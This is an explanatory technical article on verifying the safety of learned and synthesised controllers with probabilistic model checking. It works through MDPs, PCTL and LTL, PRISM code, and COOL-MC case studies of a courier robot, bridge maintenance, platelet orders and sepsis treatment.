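# Verifying the safety of learned and synthesised controllers by probabilistic model checking, compared with constrained optimisation

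## Controllers as policies, and two ways to establish that they are safe

A controller is the part of a machine or program that decides what to do next, such as which way a robot turns, whether an aircraft climbs or when a pump switches off. Most controllers act under uncertainty because wheels slip, sensors give wrong readings and people get in the way. A safety requirement therefore usually limits a probability. For instance, it may require that a delivery robot crash on at most one trip in twenty. Probabilistic model checking is a family of methods for computing that probability from a mathematical model of the controller and its surroundings. Constrained optimisation starts from the same kind of model and searches for a controller that respects the limit. The first approach developed in computer science and the second in operations research, but both use the same mathematical object,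 the Markov decision process.

### States, actions and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a set of available actions in each state. For each state s and each action a available there, P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′. At each step, an action is chosen, and the next state is then drawn at random according to these probabilities. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the process reached that state.

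A courier robot has one delivery to make. It begins in the state *start*, where it has two actions, *short* and *long*. The action *long* leads to the state *detour*, where the robot has no further choice and keeps going.

| State | Action | Next state, with probability |
|---|---|---|
| *start* | *short* | *goal* 0.90, *crash* 0.10 |
| *start* | *long* | *detour* 1 |
| *detour* | (no choice) | *goal* 0.79, *crash* 0.01, *detour* 0.20 |

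The states *goal* and *crash* are final, so a run that enters either of them stays there. Every step before that takes one unit of time. The robot's probability of reaching *crash* from *start* must be at most 0.05.

A policy is the rule by which a controller picks an action in each state. Some papers call it a "scheduler", "strategy" or "adversary". A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a randomised one draws the action from a distribution. The courier has a choice only in *start*, so it has two deterministic policies, while a randomised policy takes *short* with probability q and *long* with probability 1 − q.

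Once a policy has fixed every choice, the process that remains is purely random and is called the induced Markov chain. For the courier under the randomised policy, the chain moves from *start* to *goal* with probability 0.90q, to *crash* with probability 0.10q and to *detour* with probability 1 − q. The row for *detour* does not change.

In an induced Markov chain, the probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The reachability probability of a set of states is the total probability of the paths that enter the set, either at any time or within a stated number of steps. A safety requirement such as the courier's is an upper limit on the reachability probability of the bad states.

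*Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, gives a small example of how strongly this number depends on the policy. A system can attempt a task by a safe or a risky procedure. The safe one succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the system to the start. The risky one succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in complete failure, after which only a reset helps. The tutorial considers a policy with memory that picks the risky procedure with probability 0.4 and the safe one with probability 0.6 on the first attempt, then the safe one on every later attempt. The probability of ever failing is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A policy that always picks the risky procedure fails with probability 0.5. A policy that always picks the safe one fails with probability zero and still finishes the task with probability one, but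 it needs more than three attempts on average.

The highest failure probability that any policy can produce in this system is 0.5, and engineers often want to know this maximum. Pranger (2025) notes in the lecture slides *Probabilistic Model Checking* that if the maximum probability of reaching the bad states over all policies is at most ε, then every policy avoids them with probability at least 1 − ε. This worst-case figure matters most when the controller does not make all the choices in the model. Forejt and colleagues list an environment whose behaviour is unknown, the order in which parallel components act, and parts of the system that the modeller has left unspecified. An analyst can represent all of these as open choices and calculate the failure probability under the worst possible combination of them.

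### Why testing and step-by-step checks are not enough

An operator can estimate how often a controller crashes by running it and counting the crashes. This works well for common failures. If the courier completed 59 independent trial runs without a crash, its operator could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the crash probability is below 0.05. But the number of crash-free runs needed is roughly three divided by the limit, so a limit of one in a million requires about three million runs, and the operator has to start again if the controller changes. Shorter campaigns are easy to misread, because a controller that crashes on average once in ten thousand runs has about a 90 per cent chance of completing a thousand test runs without a crash.

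Neural network controllers make this worse because they can fail in situations far from any a tester would think to try. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, observe that these networks have complex, nonlinear decision boundaries and can behave unsafely under rare conditions or when inputs drift away from those seen in training. They add that empirical validation alone cannot rule out such behaviour.

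One response is to prove a property of single decisions. In the survey's example, a robot steers by laser range readings, and its network must never select "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead, for any sensor noise within a given bound. A solver can prove this for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range without a model of the environment. Marzari and colleagues describe such tools as the most mature in the field, but they note that a policy that is sound at every step can still violate safety over a long run, because its actions determine which states come next, and errors compound.

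Part of the problem is that small risks accumulate. If a patrol robot has a 0.01 probability of crashing on each step and no goal at which to stop, the probability that it has crashed exceeds 0.05 by its sixth step.

The other part is position, since an action can be harmless in itself and still put the controller somewhere dangerous. An example in Pranger's slides shows both effects. A robot moves on a grid of five rows with lava along the southern edge, and the method rules out any action whose risk of touching the lava within two steps exceeds 0.05, assuming the robot plays as safely as it can after that action. In the row beside the lava, only the move north is allowed, with a risk of 0.0318. One row further away, every move is allowed, including the move south, with a risk of 0.0273. A policy that always goes south from the farther row and north from the nearer one therefore uses only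 allowed actions. But the listed risks correspond to a 0.03 chance of slipping south on every attempt to go north, so two visits to the row beside the lava bring the total risk to about 0.06, and a robot that moves back and forth indefinitely will end in the lava with probability one. Limiting the risk of each action, even over two steps, does not by itself limit the risk of the whole run.

### Checking a finished policy, or searching under a constraint

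How to get a limit on the whole run depends partly on where the controller comes from. A learned controller comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator or in the world, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that the reward tends to rise. The policy is typically a deep neural network, which can take in camera images or other inputs that are impossible to list in a table, but its rule exists only as a large set of numerical weights. A synthesised controller is computed from an explicit model, and in the simplest case its policy is a table with one action for each state.

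The first way to establish safety is to check a finished policy. The analyst combines the policy with a model of the environment to obtain the induced Markov chain, computes the probability of reaching a bad state, and compares it with the limit. The policy can be a neural network or a table, as long as the analyst can determine what it does in each state of the model. The model need only cover the actions that the policy takes. The result applies only to this policy, so if the probability is too high, the engineer knows that the controller fails the requirement but not whether a better one exists.

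The second route leaves the choice of actions open and makes the limit a constraint in an optimisation problem. For the courier, this would mean minimising the expected delivery time over all policies whose crash probability is at most 0.05. Solving the problem either produces a policy that meets the limit within the model or shows that no policy does. The modeller must supply more information than for checking, because the model needs probabilities for every action in every state, including actions that the final controller will never take. As with checking, the result is only as good as the probabilities in the model.

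Both learned and synthesised controllers can take either route. An engineer may well want to check a synthesised controller again on a more detailed model than the optimiser could handle. Constraints can also be imposed during learning. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2023), in *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, design reinforcement learning algorithms that maximise the total reward over a given period while keeping the average of each of several costs below a threshold that the user sets. Model checking can also produce policies as well as check them. When it computes a maximum or minimum over all policies, it finds a policy that attains the value. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, count this by-product among its main attractions and note that in robotics the resulting strategy can be used to construct the controller.

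### How the two routes developed

MDPs predate both routes. Baier and colleagues trace them to Richard Bellman, who in 1957 considered a machine that makes perfect or defective items and sometimes breaks down. Its owner must decide when to inspect it, repair it or wait. The state is the number of items produced so far, the actions are inspections and repairs, and breakdowns and defects occur at random.

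Model checking began in the early 1980s with programs that involved no probabilities. An algorithm explored every state of a finite model and determined whether the program met a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. When computer scientists extended the idea to programs that make random choices, they first asked whether the program behaves correctly with probability one. In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, by Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, a "scheduler" makes the choices not left to chance, possibly based on the whole history. A program is correct only if it satisfies its specification with probability one under every scheduler. A scheduler is equivalent to a policy, so this criterion considers the worst case over policies. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved that the time needed grows only quadratically with the size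 of the program but doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. This is more manageable because programs tend to be large and specifications short. They had already addressed MDPs by name in *Markov Decision Processes and Regular Events* (1990).

Checking a safety limit such as the courier's means checking whether a probability meets a given bound, rather than whether it equals one. Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published the full version of a logic for such requirements, PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), in 1994. It can express, for example, that a request must have at least a 98 per cent chance of being served within two seconds. Their algorithms check PCTL formulas on Markov chains, using a number of arithmetic operations polynomial in the size of the model and the formula. A year later, other researchers presented polynomial-time algorithms for models that combine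 chance with open choices, including MDPs.

Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman and David Parker developed the software tool PRISM from around 2000. Engineers write a model in its small programming language, and PRISM checks the model's properties automatically. Storm, a tool from Joost-Pieter Katoen's group in Aachen, appeared in 2017 and accepts several modelling languages, including PRISM's.

The constrained approach comes from operations research, where linear programming has been used to solve MDPs since 1960. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (Derman and Veinott, 1972) gave an algorithm for minimising the long-run average cost of a process subject to linear constraints on how often it takes each action in each state. Earlier methods had required that the process settle into at most one group of recurring states under every fixed deterministic policy, and the paper removed that restriction.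 The standard reference is *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 2021; first published in 1999), which covers a single controller that minimises one expected cost while keeping others within limits. Many of the quantities it considers come from communication networks, such as delay, the probability of losing data, and throughput. The same framework can treat a crash as another cost to be kept low.

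For a long time the two literatures had little to do with each other, but they have since moved closer. The tutorial by Forejt and colleagues already presents multi-objective model checking, which analyses several requirements on one MDP together, as a way to synthesise controllers.

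## Writing the model and stating the requirement

A probabilistic model checker takes two inputs, a model and a requirement, and an engineer has to write both. The checker cannot check whether either one matches what the engineer intended, so a mistake in a single line can lead to a wrong verdict even if the computation is correct.

### What belongs in the state

Engineers usually define a model's states by choosing variables, such as a robot's position and battery level, rather than listing the states one by one. Every combination of values is a state. A 20 by 20 grid with ten battery levels gives 4,000 states, so there is good reason to leave out irrelevant details. Engineers must also divide continuous quantities such as speed into ranges, which loses some accuracy.

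The Markov property limits how much a model can leave out, since the state must include everything from the past that affects the next step. Suppose the courier robot's battery runs low after one step on the detour. From the second step on, its crash probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05 and its chance of arriving falls from 0.79 to 0.75. The single state *detour* is no longer enough, because what happens next depends on how long the robot has been there. With an extra variable for the low battery, the probability of crashing on the detour is 0.01 + 0.20 × (0.05 ÷ 0.80) = 0.0225. The original model, which keeps 0.01 throughout, gives 0.01 ÷ 0.80 = 0.0125, little more than half the true risk.

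In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) models the upkeep of three bridges, each with a condition rating from 0 to 9. The ratings have 1,000 combinations, but the state must also include the money left and the time until the next refill, because repairs draw on a shared budget that refills every four years. Gross assumes that the ratings show each bridge's true condition, although different inspectors can rate the same component several points apart. Without that assumption, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, in which the policy sees only observations that may fit several states. Baier and colleagues point out that many questions about such models are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case.

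If the controller has memory, the state must include that memory too. A robot that turns back after two bad sensor readings may act differently on two visits to the same place. Forejt and colleagues describe such a controller by a finite set of modes, a rule that updates the mode after each step, and a rule that picks an action from the current mode and state. The induced Markov chain then has to track both the mode and the MDP state. Their policy that takes a risk only on the first attempt needs two modes, one for the first attempt and one for everything after it. A neural network that takes the last four position readings as input needs all four in the state, which can enlarge the model enormously.

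### The courier in the PRISM language

The original courier needs only one variable, with four values. In the PRISM language the whole model is:

```
mdp

module courier
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 start, 1 detour, 2 goal, 3 crash

  [short] s=0  -> 0.90:(s'=2) + 0.10:(s'=3);
  [long]  s=0  -> (s'=1);
  [drive] s=1  -> 0.79:(s'=2) + 0.01:(s'=3) + 0.20:(s'=1);
  [stop]  s>=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "goal"  = s=2;
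label "crash" = s=3;

rewards "time"
  s<2 : 1;
endrewards
```

Each line that begins with an action name in square brackets is a guarded command. The guard, to the left of the arrow, is a condition on the current values of the variables. The possible updates and their probabilities are to the right, where `s'` means the value of `s` after the step. An update with probability one can be written without its probability, and the update `true` leaves all variables unchanged. PRISM reports an error if the probabilities in a command do not add up to one.

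The first two commands have the same guard, which lets the courier choose its route, but only because the file begins with `mdp`. If it began with `dtmc`, the keyword for a Markov chain, PRISM would treat the two commands as equally likely, according to the PRISM manual. The courier's crash probability would then be 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.0125 = 0.05625, which is not the crash probability of either route. PRISM would warn about the overlapping guards but still accept the model.

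Labels name sets of states so that requirements can refer to them. Any condition on the variables can define a label. In an example from the manual, a state counts as a failure when the temperature is above 100 and the alarm is off. The `rewards` block assigns a cost of one to each step before the run ends, so a run's total cost is its duration. PRISM also uses the word "reward" for costs.

Larger models consist of several modules. A command can read the variables of every module but can ordinarily change only those of its own. If an engineer adds a second module for a pedestrian, the robot and the pedestrian move one at a time unless their commands share an action name. In an MDP, the order of their moves is then another open choice. An engineer who overlooks this allows runs in which the robot takes ten steps while the pedestrian does not move. PRISM's *Uncertain Models* describes models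 that use intervals instead of exact numbers for probabilities the engineer knows only roughly.

### Requirements in PCTL

A PCTL requirement bounds the probability that a run has some property. The property contains a temporal operator, and PRISM's *The P operator* explains the ones the tool accepts. The main ones are `X` (next), `U` (until), `F` (eventually) and `G` (always). All except `X` can have a limit on the number of steps. The symbol `!` means "not". The last two columns of the table give the probability of each property for the courier on each route.

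| Property | True of a run if | *short* | *long* |
|---|---|---|---|
| `X "crash"` | the first step ends in a crash | 0.10 | 0 |
| `F<=2 "crash"` | the robot crashes within two steps | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| `F "crash"` | the robot ever crashes | 0.10 | 0.0125 |
| `G !"crash"` | the robot never crashes | 0.90 | 0.9875 |
| `F<=2 "goal"` | the robot delivers within two steps | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| `!"crash" U "goal"` | the robot delivers and has not crashed before | 0.90 | 0.9875 |

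The formula `a U b` means that `b` holds in some state of the run and `a` holds in every state before it. The other two unbounded operators can be defined from this one. `F b` is an until with no condition on the earlier states, and `G a` means that `a` holds in every state.

The courier's safety requirement is `P<=0.05 [ F "crash" ]`. An engineer could equally write `P>=0.95 [ G !"crash" ]`, since every run either crashes or never does. Each formula evaluates to true or false. To get the probability, the engineer writes `P=? [ F "crash" ]`, and PRISM reports the value from the initial state. With the policy fixed to *long*, the requirement is true and the value is 0.0125. Asking for the value is usually better, and it takes no extra work because the checker has to compute it anyway to compare it with the bound. The value also shows the margin. Policies with crash probabilities of 0.0499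 and 0.0001 both pass, but if the model underestimated the crash probability even slightly, the first would actually fail the requirement.

A bounded formula is true or false in each state, so it can be used inside another formula, much as a label can. One requirement in the tutorial by Forejt and colleagues is that a system that has stopped working must, with probability one, reach a state from which it has a better than 0.99 chance of running for 100 time units without interruption. The checker evaluates the innermost formula first. For the courier, it might first mark *detour* and *goal*, the states from which the crash probability is at most 0.05 under every policy. It can then compute the probability that the robot's next state is marked, which is 0.90 for *short* and 1 for *long*. A `P=?` query cannot be used inside another formula, because its result is a number.

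### Sequences and recurring events

PCTL allows only one temporal operator inside each `P`, so it cannot express the requirements of many tasks with several stages. For example, a robot might have to collect a parcel and then deliver it, completing both stages with probability at least 0.95. The PCTL formula `P>=0.95 [ F ("pickup" & P>=0.95 [ F "dropoff" ]) ]` is too weak, because a robot that completes each stage with probability 0.95 satisfies it but completes both with a probability of only about 0.90.

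Linear temporal logic (LTL) can combine temporal operators freely within a single property of a run. For example, `P>=0.95 [ F ("pickup" & F "dropoff") ]` requires that the robot reach the pickup point and then the dropoff point with probability at least 0.95. LTL can also describe behaviour that never ends. The formula `G F "charger"` means that the robot returns to its charger infinitely often.

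To check an LTL property, the model checker translates it into an automaton, a small machine that reads a run step by step and records as much of the past as the property requires. Forejt and colleagues illustrate the next step with a simpler property, that a warning must come before a shutdown. Their automaton has three states: neither has happened yet, the warning came first, or the shutdown came first. The model has four states. After the system detects a fault, there is a probability of 0.8 that it issues a warning and then shuts down, and a probability of 0.2 that it shuts down without warning.

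The checker now builds the product of the model and the automaton. Each product state pairs a model state with an automaton state, and both change together. In this example the product has six reachable states. The probability of reaching a state in which the shutdown came first is 0.2, so the property holds with probability 0.8. The product turns a question about the order of two events into one about reachability, which the checker can already answer. The automaton must be deterministic so that each run of the model corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability.

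Properties such as `G F "charger"` require one more step, because no finite part of a run can show whether they hold. The checker looks for parts of the product in which a policy can stay forever while visiting the required automaton states infinitely often. It then computes the probability of reaching one of those parts.

The time model checking takes depends heavily on the logic. Checking PCTL takes polynomial time, except that large step bounds can make it slow. A bound of a million takes seven digits to write but may need a million rounds of computation. For LTL on MDPs, Kini and Viswanathan's *Complexity of Model Checking MDPs against LTL Specifications* describes the standard method as polynomial in the size of the product of the MDP and the formula's automaton. However, the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 256 when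 n is 3 and more than four billion when n is 5.

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved that no algorithm for MDPs can avoid this growth in the worst case, but they found an algorithm for Markov chains whose running time is only singly exponential in the length of the formula. An engineer who fixes the policy before checking therefore has an easier problem in theory, as well as a smaller model. Forejt and colleagues note that in practice the automaton is still much smaller than the model.

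### Queries with no policy fixed

On the courier's MDP, `P=? [ F "crash" ]` has no single answer because the probability of a crash is 0.10 under one policy and 0.0125 under another. PRISM's `Pmax=?` and `Pmin=?` return the highest and lowest probabilities over all policies. A requirement with a bound holds on an MDP only if every policy satisfies it, so the checker compares an upper bound with the maximum and a lower bound with the minimum.

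The minimum crash probability shows whether a requirement can be met. For the courier it is 0.0125, so a limit of 0.05 is feasible. If the customer insisted on 0.01, no policy in this model would satisfy the requirement, and the engineer would have to change the robot, the routes or the limit. It makes sense to compute this minimum before training a controller.

The minimum is also useful for judging a policy after training. Gross trained a maintenance policy for the three bridges and found that it violated the safety requirement with probability 0.035 over 20 years. The theoretical minimum was zero, so a better policy could have avoided all of that risk. Because Gross invented the deterioration rates, these figures do not describe real bridges.

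When a query has no step limit, some deterministic policy without memory always attains the maximum or minimum reachability probability. With a deadline, such a policy may not be enough. In the tutorial's task, a safe and a risky procedure succeed with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5. Each attempt takes two steps, so a four-step limit allows a second attempt after a safe one. The best policy uses the safe procedure first and the risky one only on the last attempt, which gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Always using the safe procedure gives 0.51, and always using the risky one gives 0.50. A controller can match the 0.65 only if its choice depends on how many steps are left.

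The minimum can also be too optimistic, because it is taken over policies that can observe the whole state. Suppose the short route is icy on one day in ten, and the robot always crashes there when it is icy and never otherwise. If the model has a variable for ice, `Pmin=?` returns 0.00125, the value for a policy that takes the long route only on icy days. A robot with no ice sensor can do no better than 0.0125, ten times as high.

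A related difficulty arises when someone other than the controller makes some of the choices. In *property specification question*, a post on PRISM's user forum, Nanda (2022) describes a model in which an attacker picks certain actions, and reports that neither the minimum nor the maximum gave the desired result. The same would happen in the courier example if a person could walk onto the detour and raise the crash probability there to 0.08. The minimum would still be 0.0125, reached when the person stays away, and the maximum would still be 0.10, reached when the robot takes the short route. Neither query returns 0.08, the lowest risk that the robot can guarantee. Computing it requires a stochastic game, in which one player minimises the probability and the other maximises it.

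### Where specifications go wrong

Small risks accumulate, so whether a controller passes can depend on the time horizon. If the probability of an accident is 0.001 per step and the limit is 0.05, the controller easily passes a check on the next step alone. But over 1,000 steps, which take less than two minutes at ten decisions a second, the probability of at least one accident is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. The controller passes for any horizon up to 51 steps and fails for every longer one. To stay within the limit over 1,000 steps, it would need an accident probability of about 0.00005 per step. The engineer should therefore base the step bound on the length of a real mission, which requires knowing how much time one step of the model represents.

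The second part of an "until" requirement must eventually happen, which is easy to miss. If the courier has a third action, *wait*, that leaves it in *start*, a robot that waits forever never crashes but satisfies `!"crash" U "goal"` with probability zero, because it never delivers. If the engineer cares only about crashes, PRISM's "weak until" operator, `W`, is the better choice, because it also accepts runs that stay crash-free forever without reaching the goal. Leaving out the delivery requirement when delivery matters is at least as serious a mistake. With *wait* available, the minimum probability of `F "crash"` falls to zero, and an optimiser that minimises only this probability can return a controller that never moves the robot out of the depot.

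Expected-time queries need similar care. The query `R{"time"}min=? [ F "goal" ]` for the courier's delivery time returns infinity, because every policy crashes with some positive probability and a run that never reaches the goal has an infinite total by definition. If the query ends the run at either *goal* or *crash*, the expected time is 1 step for *short* and 2.25 steps for *long*, but a quick crash then counts as a quick run.

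Engineers also check whether every policy meets a bound when they want to know whether at least one does. On the courier's MDP, `P<=0.05 [ F "crash" ]` is false because the short route crashes with probability 0.10. The long route meets the limit, with a crash probability of 0.0125, so `P>0.05 [ F "crash" ]` is false as well. To find out whether some policy meets the limit, the engineer can check the negation of the second formula, `!(P>0.05 [ F "crash" ])`, or look at the minimum crash probability. A minimum of 0.0125 does not guarantee that an existing controller meets the limit, since that controller may take the short route.

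A mistake in a label can be harder to spot because it tends to make the result look good. If the condition for `"crash"` describes no reachable state, the crash probability is zero under every policy and the requirement holds. To catch this, the engineer can first compute `Pmax=? [ F "crash" ]`, the courier's highest crash probability under any policy. If it is zero, the engineer should look for the error in the model.

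## Checking a learned policy step by step

The minimum and maximum over all policies do not show how one trained network behaves. A program can determine this by running the network on each state the controller can reach and recording the action it selects. This method does not analyse the network's weights, so it works for networks of any size or design, although larger networks take longer to run.

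### Building the induced chain

The procedure requires a finite model, such as the courier's PRISM file, and a policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. The procedure keeps a list of states to process, starting with only the initial state.

1. Take a state off the list, feed its variables into the policy and read off the action.
2. Look up that action's possible next states and their probabilities in the model, and add these transitions to the chain.
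3. Put each next state on the list unless it has appeared before.
4. Repeat from step 1 until the list is empty.

The program ignores actions that the policy does not select. Since the model is finite, new states eventually stop appearing, and the chain is then complete.

If a trained courier policy selects *long* in *start*, the first pass adds *detour*, and the second adds *goal* and *crash*. Both are final, so the chain has four states. If the policy selects *short* instead, the first pass adds *goal* and *crash*, and the program finishes with three states. It never reaches *detour*, so it never runs the network there.

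The program can also stop exploring at any state that settles the requirement. For the query `F "crash"`, it can stop at a crash because nothing that happens afterwards changes the result. The size of the chain therefore depends on the query as well as the policy.

Gross, Jansen, Junges and colleagues built this procedure into COOL-MC, an open-source tool released in 2022. It connects reinforcement learning software to Storm and runs the network each time Storm's model builder reaches a new state. If the network selects an action that the model does not offer in that state, such as a repair that the budget cannot cover, COOL-MC takes the first available action in alphabetical order, as Gross explains in the bridge study. The computed probability applies to the network combined with this fallback rule, so the real controller needs the same rule.

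### Solving for the crash probability

Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching *crash* from state s of the finished chain. Three rules determine it:

- x(s) = 1 if s is *crash*.
- x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to *crash*.
- For every other state, x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′.

The third rule averages the crash probabilities of the next states, weighted by how likely each of them is. With the policy fixed to *long*, it gives two equations:

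x(*start*) = x(*detour*)

x(*detour*) = 0.79 · 0 + 0.01 · 1 + 0.20 · x(*detour*)

The second equation gives x(*detour*) = 0.01 ÷ 0.80 = 0.0125, and x(*start*) has the same value.

The checker has to find the states with probability zero before it solves the equations. The state *goal* leads only to itself, so the third rule would give x(*goal*) = x(*goal*), which any number satisfies. A solution with x(*goal*) = 1 would wrongly imply that the detour always ends in a crash. To avoid this, the checker searches backwards from *crash* along the transitions and sets x(s) to zero for every state the search does not reach.

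Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, writes the remaining equations as x = A·x + b. The matrix A holds the transition probabilities within the set of states whose values are still unknown, and the vector b holds each of these states' probability of entering the target in one step. Katoen proves that the system has exactly one solution. If two solutions differ by d, then d = A·d, and therefore d = Aⁿ·d for every n. The entries of Aⁿ are the probabilities of moving from one state in the set to another in n steps without leaving the set. They shrink to zero as n grows, because every state in the set has some path to the target, so d must be zero.

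A chain with a million states has up to a million equations. Solving them exactly by elimination usually takes too much time and memory, so model checkers often use iteration. The program sets every unknown to zero, computes the right-hand sides, uses the results as the new values, and repeats. For *detour* this gives 0.01, then 0.012, 0.0124 and 0.01248, approaching 0.0125. The gap to 0.0125 shrinks to a fifth in each round because the robot stays on the detour with probability 0.20.

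After n rounds of this method, known as value iteration, the value is the probability of a crash within n steps, so a query with a deadline, such as `F<=2 "crash"`, needs exactly as many rounds as its step limit. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that for a query without a deadline, the values never exceed the true probability. A program that stops too early therefore understates the risk, and the next section explains how to control that error.

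The last step is to compare the crash probability from *start* with the courier's limit of 0.05. It is 0.0125 for a policy that takes *long*, which passes, and 0.10 for one that takes *short*, which fails.

### Policies that choose at random

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a network that outputs a probability for each action, and the controller then draws its action at random. Checking such a policy requires two changes to the procedure. The program follows every action that has a positive probability, and it weights each transition by the policy's own probabilities:

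P_π(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions. The result is again an ordinary Markov chain, so the equations stay the same.

The 2022 version of COOL-MC followed only the most likely action in each state, which can give the wrong result. If the courier's policy takes *short* with probability 0.45 and *long* with probability 0.55, this version checks only *long* and reports a crash probability of 0.0125. The true probability is 0.45 × 0.10 + 0.55 × 0.0125, or about 0.052, so the policy fails.

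*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) replaces the shortcut with the full calculation and compares the two. In a simplified version of the game *Crazy Climber*, where a player climbs a wall while avoiding falling objects, the shortcut put the probability of a collision at zero, and the full calculation put it at one. In two other games, the methods gave matching probabilities of reaching the goal or of colliding.

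The full calculation takes much more computation, however. The output layer of such a network typically gives every action at least a tiny probability, so the chain can contain every state that any policy could reach. In *Crazy Climber*, it had 40,960 states, as many as the MDP, while the shortcut needed 8,192. Building and checking the chain took about 22 minutes instead of two and a half. An engineer can avoid the larger chain by having the controller always take the most likely action. The smaller chain is then correct, as long as the controller also runs that way after deployment.

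The same formula can include randomness from the hardware that runs the policy. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) applies it to policies that run as quantum circuits, where each measurement has a random outcome and hardware noise changes the outcome probabilities. The noise model determines the action probabilities, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. For a physical device, the result is approximate because nobody knows the device's noise exactly.

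### How much smaller the chain can be

Following only the policy's chosen action in each state removes transitions from states with more than one available action. It removes states only if the system cannot reach them under the policy. The reduction in model size varies greatly.

A 2026 study by Gross examines a regional blood bank that orders platelets, which keep for only a few days. Each state records the day of the week, the stock in each of five age classes and the order on its way. On weekdays the policy can order up to 30 units, as long as the total fits in storage. Allowing every permitted order produces about 1.7 million states. The trained policy places one particular order in each state, which reduces the number to 5,209.

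In Gross's *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), all 717 states of the MDP remain reachable under the trained policy, so the chain built from the policy has as many states as the MDP. The model comes from the hospital records of about 17,000 patients, and the policy chooses among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The outcome of each treatment is so uncertain that a state in the chain has, on average, about 49 possible next states.

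The table compares these two models with the bridge network and with a test from the 2022 COOL-MC paper, in which an agent on a 10 by 10 grid must avoid two moving obstacles. All four chains follow a single action in each state.

| Model | States in MDP | States in chain | Transitions in MDP | Transitions in chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platelet orders | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 20,369,593 | 41,987 |
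| Three bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 | 50,915,203 | 227,468 |
| Collision avoidance | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 |
| Sepsis treatment | 717 | 717 | 112,821 | 35,045 |

The collision-avoidance chain has one state for each way to place three objects on 100 cells. The policy controls where the agent goes, but the obstacles move on their own, so every combination still occurs. Fixing the policy nevertheless removed three quarters of the transitions. This was enough for Storm to check the chain on the 8-gigabyte laptop that Gross, Jansen and colleagues used, whereas it ran out of memory on the MDP. On a 12 by 12 grid, the chain had almost three million states, and the check failed as well.

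Most of the time goes into building the chain, because the program has to run the network in every state. On the 10 by 10 grid, construction took 52 minutes and the calculation less than four.

The three 2026 studies all use models small enough for Storm to analyse in full, which is how Gross knows the best value any policy could achieve. The studies therefore did not strictly need the smaller chain. The collision-avoidance test is better evidence that the method can handle models that are otherwise too large, although the gain there was modest.

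### Four queries about three bridges

In the bridge study, Gross used the induced chain to examine a trained maintenance policy. Every year, the policy chooses no work, minor maintenance, major maintenance or full replacement for each of three bridges, which gives 64 combinations. Only replacing all three bridges at once exceeds a full budget. The policy is a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons each. The table shows the results of four queries over the 20-year period.

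| Event | Probability | States in chain |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 0.0355 | 27,856 |
| A bridge reaches critical condition | 0.1191 | 13,766 |
| A bridge reaches poor condition | 0.3616 | 5,174 |
| The maintenance budget runs out | 0.00000117 | 27,033 |

The chain for poor condition is the smallest because the program can stop following a run as soon as one bridge becomes poor. Each query took less than a minute, including the time to build the chain.

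About 30 per cent of the runs in which a bridge becomes critical end in a failure (the first answer divided by the second). The policy also almost never uses up its budget, so it lets bridges fail while it still has money to spend.

The best achievable probability is zero for each of the four events. This is plausible in the model because all the bridges start in good condition or better and an unmaintained bridge drops by at most one rating a year, so a policy has years to intervene. The trained policy does not reach that optimum, although it would meet a requirement that the failure probability be at most 0.05.

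### Changing the policy and checking again

A failure probability does not identify the decisions that cause the failures. To investigate this, Gross took one action, substituted another wherever the policy selected it, rebuilt the chain and reran the query. This does not require retraining the network.

Substituting major maintenance for every full replacement left the failure probability at 3.55 per cent. Gross concludes that full replacement, which costs twice as much, is unnecessary. This is true of the trained policy, but a better policy might use full replacements when they would prevent failures. Substituting major maintenance for all minor maintenance made the budget about 19 times as likely to run out, although the probability was still only about 0.00002.

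Gross also changed the network's input while keeping the original model of the bridges. In one test, the network received a rating for the first bridge with three levels instead of ten. The failure probability hardly changed, so this policy does not depend on a precise inspection of that bridge.

In another test, the year given to the network was always one of the last four in the planning period. The failure probability rose from 3.55 to 7.5 per cent. Gross attributes the rise to the policy having learned to neglect maintenance near the end, because a bridge that fails after year 20 does not reduce its reward. This is consistent with how the reward works, but the test also gave the network unusual inputs, such as three nearly new bridges in year 17. Part of the increase may therefore come from poor decisions in situations that the network rarely met in training.

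Gross invented most of the deterioration rates behind these percentages and took only those for ratings 4 to 7 from an earlier model of bridge cables. The study also covers only one training run, and another run of the same algorithm could produce a policy with different weaknesses.

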